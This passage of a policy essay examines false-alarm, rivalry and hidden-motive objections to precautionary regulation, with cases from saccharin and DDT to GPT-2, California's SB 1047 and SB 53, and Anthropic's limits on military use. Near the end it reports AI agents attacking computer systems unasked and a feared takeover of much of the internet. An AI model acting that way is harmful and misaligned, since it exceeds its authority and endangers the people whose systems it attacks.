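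The argument about 800 cans was popular but weak, since almost every animal test uses doses like that. Better evidence began to arrive in 1980, when the National Cancer Institute compared about 3,000 bladder cancer patients with nearly 6,000 other people and found no general link to sweeteners. Researchers then found that high doses of saccharin form crystals in rat urine, which has a different chemistry from ours, and that the crystals damage the bladder lining until the regrowing cells produce tumours. The government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and Congress abolished the label that December.

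The critics were right about saccharin and right that the Delaney Clause was too rigid. Neither they nor the FDA could have known about the crystals in 1977. Congress's compromise kept saccharin on sale while scientists investigated, which probably limited the lasting damage to the agency.

### Rachel Carson and DDT

In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson argued that farmers and governments were spraying insecticides, especially DDT, while knowing little about how the chemicals affected wildlife and people. She also wrote that it was not her contention "that chemical insecticides must never be used".

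The chemical industry treated Rachel Carson as a crank after she published *Silent Spring*. A trade association paid for a publicity campaign, Monsanto published a parody about a world overrun by insects, and a chemist at American Cyanamid said that following her would return humanity to the Dark Ages. *Time* called her case hysterically overemphatic. Much of the criticism concerned her character and assumed that a woman who wrote lyrically about birds must be emotional about evidence. The most important response came from outside the dispute in May 1963, when President Kennedy's science advisers reviewed pesticides and largely supported her. Some of the press then changed its tone. Carson died in 1964, eight years before the EPA ended most American uses of DDT, with an exception for public health.

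The charge returned in the 2000s in a much harsher form. Free-market groups and commentators said Carson's false alarm had killed millions of Africans by leading the world to give up DDT, the best weapon against malaria mosquitoes. In his novel *State of Fear* (2004), Michael Crichton had a character say that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler. In 2007, the centenary of Carson's birth, the Competitive Enterprise Institute ran a website called Rachel Was Wrong, and a senator blocked a resolution honouring her.

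This version combines the false-alarm charge with the cost-of-delay charge, and its history is mostly wrong. The American ban did not apply to other countries, and the 2001 Stockholm treaty on persistent pollutants allows DDT for disease control. Mosquitoes were also becoming resistant to DDT, partly because farmers had sprayed so much of it on crops. Carson had devoted a chapter to resistance.

The critics were right on a smaller point, that some aid donors disliked paying for DDT even to spray the inside walls of houses, where it does little harm to wildlife. South Africa switched to other insecticides in 1996. A mosquito resistant to the new insecticides spread, and recorded malaria cases rose from around 10,000 a year to more than 60,000 in 2000. The country went back to DDT and introduced better drugs, and cases fell steeply. In 2006 the World Health Organization publicly endorsed indoor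 spraying, including with DDT. None of this shows that Carson was wrong about the effects of pesticides on fields and rivers, but defenders who answered only that she had never called for a ban did not address the valid complaint about indoor spraying.

### The deliberate production of doubt

Some false-alarm charges come from people who know the alarm is justified. In December 1953, after experiments had shown that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The following month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said that the evidence was inconclusive and promised to pay for research.

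Much of the research the companies paid for was respectable, but they favoured work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as heredity and air pollution, and each new possibility let them say that scientists still disagreed. They didn't need to show that cigarettes were safe, because a smoker who believes that the experts are divided has a reason to wait, and so does a legislator. In 1969 a Brown & Williamson executive described the method in a memo: "Doubt is our product". The public learned of the method through leaks and lawsuits, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired to deceive people for decades.

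In the 1990s the method spread to other subjects. After the EPA concluded that second-hand smoke caused lung cancer, Philip Morris helped set up the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which attacked "junk science" in general. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz (2001) traced the coalition's origins through the company's own papers. By also complaining about research on pesticides, dioxin and global warming, the coalition could pass for a defender of science rather than a tobacco lobby.

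Knowing this, a health agency may be too quick to dismiss every sceptic as paid. The diet-drink industry had just as obvious an interest in the dispute over saccharin, yet its conclusion was correct.

### Counting the false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to find out how often the charge is true. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if a regulator had acted against the suspected danger and there was at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger did not exist. Hansen and Tickner list all 88 cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency.

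| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The action risked creating a different danger | 6 | Alar |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

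The other three genuine cases were the long American reluctance to allow irradiated food, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that turned out mild, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. The vaccinations did real harm. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new flu strain, President Ford's advisers unanimously backed vaccinating the whole country. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease reappeared, but his colleagues barely discussed the idea. About 40 million people got the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare paralysing illness that turned out to be more common among the vaccinated.

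Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced because they are so rare. Their figures can't support that, because they sampled accusations of false alarm rather than precautionary rules, and most of the accusations came from a few critics' books. About 40 of the 88 on their list came from a book published by Whelan's organisation or from one by Steven Milloy, who had run the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. Such critics had good reason to make their lists long, and they included acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and second-hand smoke. The small share of accusations that held up shows how often these critics were right, but little about how often regulators were wrong. The count also omits small, pointless restrictions that no one bothered to write a book about.

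The definition matters as much as the sample. A case does not count as a false alarm if regulators acted on a suspicion and the evidence never settled. Excluding the cases where no regulator acted and those involving other harms or a new danger leaves 64. Of these, 6% are false alarms if every unsettled risk turns out to be real, and 56% if none does. The definition also excludes the MMR scare because health agencies stood by the vaccine throughout, even though the scare was baseless and led British parents to refuse the vaccine. A commentary published by Cambridge Network objected to this part of the definition.

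Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, complained that the researchers had also called some risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as measurements. He has a point, since the study lists monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators consider this flavouring safe for nearly everyone. Even so, the study is useful because it shows that a confident published list of scares is poor evidence that the items on it were scares.

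### What repeated false warnings do

Tornado warnings allow a cleaner test, because within an hour everyone knows whether the tornado came. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornadoes of similar strength and timing in parts of the United States with different rates of false warnings. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false warnings were more common. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

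Earlier warnings also save lives, but forecasters who warn earlier and more often raise more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that the benefit of earlier warnings and the harm from false alarms were about equal, so the weather service could not reduce casualties just by warning more readily. In 2011 tornadoes struck the Birmingham area of Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings had been false. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a local forecaster said he had no doubt the false alarms had killed people, though one bad season isn't enough to establish that.

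We don't know how far this finding applies to chemicals or AI. Tornado warnings come from one agency, about one danger, to the same households year after year. The warnings about saccharin in 1977 and apples in 1989 came from different people and concerned different subjects, and nobody has measured the effect of false alarms in such cases nearly as well. Still, the finding is evidence that unnecessary warnings can do harm.

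### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. In one example, it wrote a plausible news report about unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It named fake news, impersonation and spam as possible misuses. It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

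Headlines turned this into a story about a machine too dangerous to release. Many researchers were scornful. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Others said the company wanted publicity, or that it was keeping academics from studying the model while doing little to stop a determined spammer. In August two recent Brown University graduates trained their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing and put it online.

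OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". As far as anyone has shown, GPT-2 never did much harm, and the alarm about it was largely false. But because OpenAI kept releasing versions, outsiders could check whether the alarm was justified, which they could not have done if it had permanently refused to release the model. By comparison, the saccharin warning label remained for 23 years.

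Critics have cited the GPT-2 episode ever since, including when an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training more powerful systems. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has used it to argue that warnings about the next model deserve the same scepticism. His argument is reasonable if the people who wrote the 2019 announcement make the same prediction again, but it is weaker against warnings about later models, which can do far more than GPT-2 could.

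Defenders say that OpenAI expected to build something dangerous eventually and wanted to practise caution first. Five years after GPT-2's release, Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director at the time, concluded that the company had been roughly right about the misuses but wrong about how soon they would come. Cheap machine-written spam and fake news sites did become common after 2022, with much better models. But because the warning came several years early, it looked wrong at the time, and OpenAI lost some credibility over a model that could barely keep a story coherent for a page.

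## The charge that restraint helps a rival

Some critics of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 thought the model was harmless. Others argued that even if it were dangerous, holding it back protected nobody, because somebody else would soon build the same thing. The two Brown graduates did so within about six months.

People who argue that restraint helps a rival can accept every warning about a technology. A frightening warning may even help them, because the more powerful a technology sounds, the worse it seems to let a rival have it first. The debate moves from whether the technology is safe to who will get it first, so a regulator who brings more safety data no longer addresses her opponents' argument.

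The threshold for precaution, *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*), shows why the charge needs no denial of the danger. The formula assumes that a restriction prevents the whole of the harm, *H*. Suppose instead that there is a chance *r* that a rival will release the same product anyway and that the harm will then reach us regardless. The restriction now prevents only a share (1 − *r*) of *H*, and the threshold becomes

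*p* > *B* / (*B* + (1 − *r*) × *H*)

If *H* is ten times *B*, as before, the threshold climbs steeply as the rival becomes more likely to go ahead.

| Chance that a rival goes ahead anyway | Restrict only if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 100% | Never restrict |

An official can therefore believe that a product has a 40% chance of causing a disaster and still vote to allow it, if she is 90% sure that a rival will cause the disaster anyway. If coming second is itself a loss, she can accept an even higher risk. But the calculation assumes that the harm will cross the border, so it does not apply to airliner noise.

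### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed federal money to a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American had just taken options on six of them. *The Supersonic Transport*, by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel (1974), describes officials who seem to have realised that the plane was premature and might be uneconomic and unbearably loud, but who saw no way out of the competition.

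In 1969 a panel reviewing the project for President Nixon found that the foreign threat was not materialising, because Concorde looked too noisy and too expensive to run. A group of outside experts told him to cancel the American plane. Nixon went ahead, saying he wanted the country "to continue to lead the world in air transport", and his administration kept the experts' report secret.

Supporters then made the rivalry charge forcefully. Time's *Showdown on the SST* describes unions and the aerospace industry campaigning together on national prestige, thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in profits. One newspaper advertisement showed the Soviet airliner, the Tu-144, and called it "the best that rubles could buy". Some senators turned the environmental objection into a reason to go ahead, arguing that foreign manufacturers would care less about pollution and noise, so Americans should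 build the plane to make sure that somebody built it responsibly.

In March 1971 the House narrowly voted to end funding for the supersonic transport (SST), and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that Nixon telephoned one wavering senator and wrote to another, Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, saying he was keeping open a naval shipyard on her state's border. Both voted against him, as did 15 other Republicans. The House reversed itself in May, and Nixon's *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* praised it for preserving technological leadership and workers' skills. The Senate again refused, 58 to 37.

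Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that the main cause of the defeat was the sonic boom, the shock wave that a supersonic plane drags along the ground beneath its whole route. In 1964 the government tested the public's tolerance by sending eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of those polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. Primack and von Hippel agree that the noise made the plane a national issue, but think Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Both could be right, since legislators whose constituents were angry about noise still needed a reason they could defend publicly for voting against jobs.

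Opponents supplied that reason by arguing that the race was not worth winning. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, published statements against the plane. George Eads, a Princeton economist, reminded Congress that supporters of an earlier American project had warned about a British jet airliner, the Comet, which proved expensive to run and prone to breaking up in flight. When the government sent each member of Congress a map of the contracts his state would receive, Eads drew one showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

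The rival also needed American customers and airports. The government later banned commercial jets from making sonic booms over land, and the rule applied to Concorde as well as to anything Boeing might have built. A country with a large market can sometimes restrain a foreign competitor in this way, which makes the rivalry charge much weaker.

The vote was easier to win than most safety interventions because Congress declined to pay for the plane but left Boeing free to build it. The vote also came early. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* suggests that the arguments about leadership and trade might have prevailed if more money and jobs had already depended on the project.

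Some of the warnings came true. HistoryLink reports that Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers, although its Seattle workforce had already shrunk by 46,000 in two years because airlines were not buying enough ordinary jets. But Senator Barry Goldwater wrongly predicted that the United States would lose its lead in building aircraft within ten years. Pan American and TWA dropped their Concorde options in 1973, and only the British and French national airlines ever bought the plane. Airbus eventually caught up with Boeing, but by selling subsonic aircraft.

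### Two California bills

The rival can also be another US state. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful AI models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths. OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that rules with implications for national security should be made by the federal government. Wiener replied that leaving would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

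A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill about the same class of model.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | None required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
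| Penalties | Fines tied to the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Drafting | Wiener worked with AI safety groups, and amended the bill heavily after companies objected | Wiener drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto |
| Companies | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI pressed for federal rules instead; OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it once Newsom had signed |
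| Main case for it | Preventing disasters | Openness about precautions that the companies said they already took |
| Main case against it | It would drive developers away and punish them for other people's misuse | It would add to a patchwork of state rules |

Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not explain the difference. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

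A weaker rivalry charge doesn't explain the bills' different outcomes either. In January 2025, between the two bills, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best, and American politicians talked about the race with China more than before. Critics pressed the charge harder against SB 53, but the bill gave them less to attack. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little time when the law requires one, whereas a company that might be sued over a catastrophe has to decide whether to release its model at all.

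The change in the text is probably the most important difference, and it explains much of the change in the companies' positions. The expert report also helped because one of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so opponents could hardly describe the second bill as the work of alarmists. The political situation had changed too. Congress had just refused to stop states from regulating AI, and Newsom had reasons to be seen opposing the Trump administration. With only two bills to compare, nobody can separate these causes.

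Anthropic also used rivalry to argue for SB 53, saying that without a common requirement, companies competing to build stronger models would be tempted to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes. This answer works between firms in one market because one legislature can bind them all. To pass the bill, California gave up the duty to prevent a catastrophe and kept mainly the duty to describe precautions against one.

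### Attempts to override the states

Companies that disliked state laws could also ask the federal government to override them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security, and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a tax and spending bill, and supporters said that without it the country would lose the AI race to China.

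In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Opponents talked about children and musicians. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had recently protected singers from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter moratorium with exemptions. She then abandoned it because she thought it would still leave children and artists exposed. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected to losing their powers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

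The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, it was bound to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Many of the 99 senators who voted that way still wanted a single national standard. But the vote does show that an appeal to China can fail within the party that makes it most often, when opponents can point to people at home whom the measure would hurt. Opponents of the supersonic transport had used the sonic boom in the same way in 1971.

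Supporters of an override tried again that autumn, when House Republicans sought to attach one to the annual defence bill. President Trump warned that China would catch up if each state made its own rules, but the Republicans gave up in December. Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as a ban on state regulation, which overstates it, since a president cannot repeal a state's law. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline of the legislation it wanted, but Congress had still not passed an override by that November's elections.

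The argument about China persisted. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a slower pace in September 2026, Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reported concerns about innovation, competition and China.

### How often the argument appears

Birhane and colleagues tried to count such arguments in the news. They took 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 Reuters articles from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people read each article and recorded any sign of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules or regulators meant to restrain it, and any argument that would justify such capture.

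They found at least one such argument in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and the next was complaints about red tape, in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about "falling behind" and "the AI race", came third, and competitiveness came fourth, with 12. When an article reported a government repeating the industry's position, competitiveness was the argument that most often accompanied it.

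The forum articles raise these totals. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 24% of them but only 13% of the Reuters articles, and the figures for competitiveness were 24% and 8%. The researchers collected the forum articles while looking for examples of capture, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage.

The coding was also difficult. Before discussing their differences, the two readers recorded exactly the same mechanisms of capture for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled each disagreement together, which is reasonable but makes the result depend on judgements that another team might not share. A more basic problem is that the study treats these arguments as justifications for capture from the start. A minister who sincerely believes that a rule will lead to job losses, and who may be right, gets the same label as one repeating a lobbyist's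 brief. The count shows that such arguments are common in news about AI regulation, but it can't show how many are false or whether they change anyone's mind. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about their effect.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, whose funders include an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, wanted light national rules to replace state ones. Public First, which received $20 million from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

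Sledge (2026) traced the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his figures, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one man, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in the New York legislature and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June. Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

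Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still held $34 million in cash. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Sledge links the groups' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

The November results were poor for the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI groups lost, and that Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow" to the campaign against regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI groups at $250 million. She finds that they won the races they were always going to win, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

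These results don't show how the public judged the rivalry charge, because candidates lose for many reasons and the advertisements often had little to do with competition. One advertisement against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. Such spending can also be useful without winning most races. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill may remember what happened to Bores more clearly than what happened in South Carolina.

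### Abiri's case and the best reply to it

Abiri, a law professor in China, calls the policy behind the rivalry charge the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up oversight now to win the race and plan to deal with safety afterwards. He argues that this makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and winning makes a country safer on balance, but he rejects all three claims.

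Abiri cites a public ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and each new technique makes it cheaper to copy the last achievement. The price of running a model at a given level of ability fell about 280-fold in two years.

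He also points out that Beijing uses the same argument. China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, and a scholar he quotes thinks the lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. But the rules kept security assessments and strict content controls. American politicians who say that China does not regulate AI are therefore wrong, although much of what China regulates is political speech.

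The best reply to Abiri uses his own numbers. If rivals catch up within months, a country that stops for a year will probably fall behind, so rapid copying weakens the case for a long pause as well as the case for a lasting lead. The best Chinese models still trailed the best American ones by some months in late 2026. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader might pull further ahead while the follower was still copying. It could also matter in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw first can repair or exploit it.

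Sometimes a rival does cheat. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and signed a treaty banning them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. A warning that Moscow would ignore the treaty would have been right. Yet the United States lost little by its restraint, because its officials had already judged that these weapons added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal. Warnings about a rival can also be wrong. In the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was well ahead.

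Abiri's second point, that regulation does little to slow developers, holds for some rules but not others. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can help companies, and SB 53 is a fair example of a rule that costs a rich company very little. But most of his evidence does not apply to a requirement to stop training for six months, and the charge that restraint helps a rival is much stronger against that.

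His third point matters most if the danger is that people lose control of an AI system. The United States gains a weapon if it beats China to a new missile, but with a system that nobody can control, getting there first means having the accident first. Someone who believes in that danger has less reason to race than someone who thinks the system will obey its owner. The two may say the same things about China while disagreeing about the technology.

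Each side may race because it fears being the only one to hold back, even if both would prefer that nobody raced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Abiri's title refers to this trap. It makes *r*, the chance that the rival goes ahead, depend partly on what we do. When a government cites its rival's speed as a reason to drop its own rules, it gives the rival the same reason to drop its rules.

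Kennedy faced a version of this problem in June 1963, five days after he committed the country to the supersonic airliner. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty. A conditional promise answers the charge that restraint helps a rival, because it ends if the rival does not show the same restraint. But each side has to be able to see what the other is doing. Aircraft could pick up the fallout from an atmospheric test thousands of miles away. The two sides could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty left those tests out. Training an AI model leaves no similar trace in the air, but the largest training runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and those are hard to hide.

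## The charge of hidden motives

Some critics claim that talk of safety hides a wish for profit or power. Nobody can check a person's motives for supporting a rule the way countries could check whether their rivals were keeping the 1963 nuclear test ban.

More evidence about the danger does not answer these critics, because an honest supporter and a dishonest one would both cite it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company backing a rule is sincere, and the company then publishes a study showing that the danger is serious. If 90% of sincere companies and 90% of scheming ones would publish such a study, the chance is still 50%. Now suppose the company accepts an expensive restriction, which 60% of sincere companies would do but only 10% of scheming ones. The chance that it is sincere rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%.

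Alarming evidence can even make the suspicion worse, because a more serious danger seems to justify stricter rules, and stricter rules are worth more to a company that can already meet them.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how sincere and self-interested people come to support the same rule. His example was laws in the American South that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support them because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, quietly profit from them because their legal competitors have to shut for a day. The Baptists give legislators a respectable reason to vote for the law.

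Self-interest often affects the details of a rule more than whether it exists. In 1977 environmentalists wanted Congress to cut sulphur pollution from new power stations. Many stations could have met that goal by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. But eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and the miners' union backed a law that in effect made every new coal plant install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, so that power companies could go on burning eastern coal. The pollution was real and the environmentalists were sincere, but the country paid more than it needed to for the reduction.

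A critic who finds a bootlegger has therefore not shown that the Baptists are lying or that the rule is bad. People also tend to overestimate how much self-interest drives others, as Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported in 1998. Students in one of their studies expected a payment to increase their classmates' willingness to give blood by much more than it did. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) asked Democrats and Republicans, and Israelis and Palestinians, what moved each side in their conflict. Each group thought its own side acted mainly out of love for its own people and its opponents mainly out of hatred. The American partisans judged each other less harshly when the researchers paid them for accurate answers, so some of the bias seems to be carelessness.

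Four questions give an outsider something better than a guess:

- Does the measure cost its advocate anything? Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in 1966 that a convicted criminal was far more persuasive when he argued for tougher courts than for more lenient ones.
- Do experts with nothing to gain agree about the danger?
- Did the advocate hold the view before having an interest in it?
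- Who controls enforcement? A sincere advocate can still bend a rule later if the advocate also decides what it means.

### Hormones in European beef

In 1980 Italian authorities found the synthetic hormone DES in baby food made from veal. DES had caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it while pregnant, and many European shoppers stopped buying veal. Over the next few years the European Community, now the European Union, banned farmers from using hormones to make cattle grow faster. From 1989 it applied the ban to imports, which shut out most American beef.

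American officials called this protectionism, and they had some grounds. The Community had huge stocks of unsold beef, so a ban on growth promoters was convenient. In 1982 a group of scientists appointed by the European Commission reported that three natural hormones were harmless when farmers used them properly. The Commission suspended the group before it had finished its work on the synthetic ones. In 1995 the international body that sets food standards approved safe limits for hormone residues by only 33 votes to 29.

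The United States and Canada took the case to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules let a country set stricter health protections than international standards if it bases them on a risk assessment. In January 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the Europeans because none of their studies was specific enough about the risk from hormone residues in meat. But the judges overturned an earlier finding that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. They pointed to the public's anxiety and scandals over black-market hormones, and refused to infer that the real purpose was to protect European farmers.

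The judges ruled that the Europeans had not done the work that would justify the ban, but did not decide whether the beef was safe, so both sides could claim some vindication. Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 the United States imposed tariffs of 100% on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, including Roquefort cheese and truffles. In 2008 the appeal judges could not determine whether newer European studies justified the ban. The two sides settled most of the dispute in 2009, when Europe agreed to admit more high-quality beef from untreated cattle. That concession is better evidence about motive than any of the studies, because a government that only wanted to keep American beef out would have had little reason to make it.

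### Europe's halt on modified crops

European governments approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. In June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the European Community had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, and American politicians again accused Europe of using unscientific fears to protect its farmers.

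In 2006 a WTO panel found that the Europeans had caused "undue delay" in their own approval procedure, in general and for 24 of the 27 products it examined. It also found that six countries' bans on crops the Community had already approved were not based on a proper risk assessment. The panel stated that it had not examined whether modified foods were safe, or whether Europe was entitled to require approval before sale. It rejected Argentina's claim that Europe treated imports worse than its own produce, because Argentina hadn't shown that the treatment was due to the crops' foreign origin rather than a belief that they were less safe.

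Some European companies may still have gained from slow approvals of modified crops. In a 2004 article, Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argued that the delays suited Europe's chemical firms, which were strong in pesticides but behind the Americans in modified seeds. Their argument is a reasonable account of who benefited, but it does not explain why so many shoppers disliked the crops.

A 2015 EU law lets member states ban the growing of an approved genetically modified crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and more than half of them quickly used it. Critics can still call those bans bad policy, but it is much harder to accuse governments of using safety as a pretext when they can state their other reasons openly.

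### Anthropic's limits on military use

In the hormone and crop disputes, critics accused governments of protecting an industry. In early 2026, the American government accused the company Anthropic of using safety to gain power over the armed forces.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic until 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, saying that the models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about citizens.

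Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then wrote that Anthropic's true objective was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei had written the day before that the department, not private companies, made military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Two fixed exclusions are much narrower than a veto over operations. The department had also said it had no interest in either excluded use.

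But Hegseth's charge contained a serious point. Somebody has to decide whether analysing a given database counts as mass surveillance, and under Anthropic's terms an unelected company would have had a large say. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. It said the deal ruled out the same two uses, but it accepted the phrase about all lawful purposes. The dispute was therefore at least as much about who would interpret the limits as about what the limits were.

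The government's motives are also open to question. Officials had threatened both to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude and to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a combination that makes little sense if the aim was only to protect the armed forces. Hegseth chose the label and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the formal letter was much narrower and covered only the use of Claude in military contracts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the label while it considered the case.

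### The call to pace the frontier

Seven months later Anthropic was again accused of hidden motives, this time over money and market power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry had to slow the growth of AI capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. That incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

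Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so they could check whether the companies kept their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

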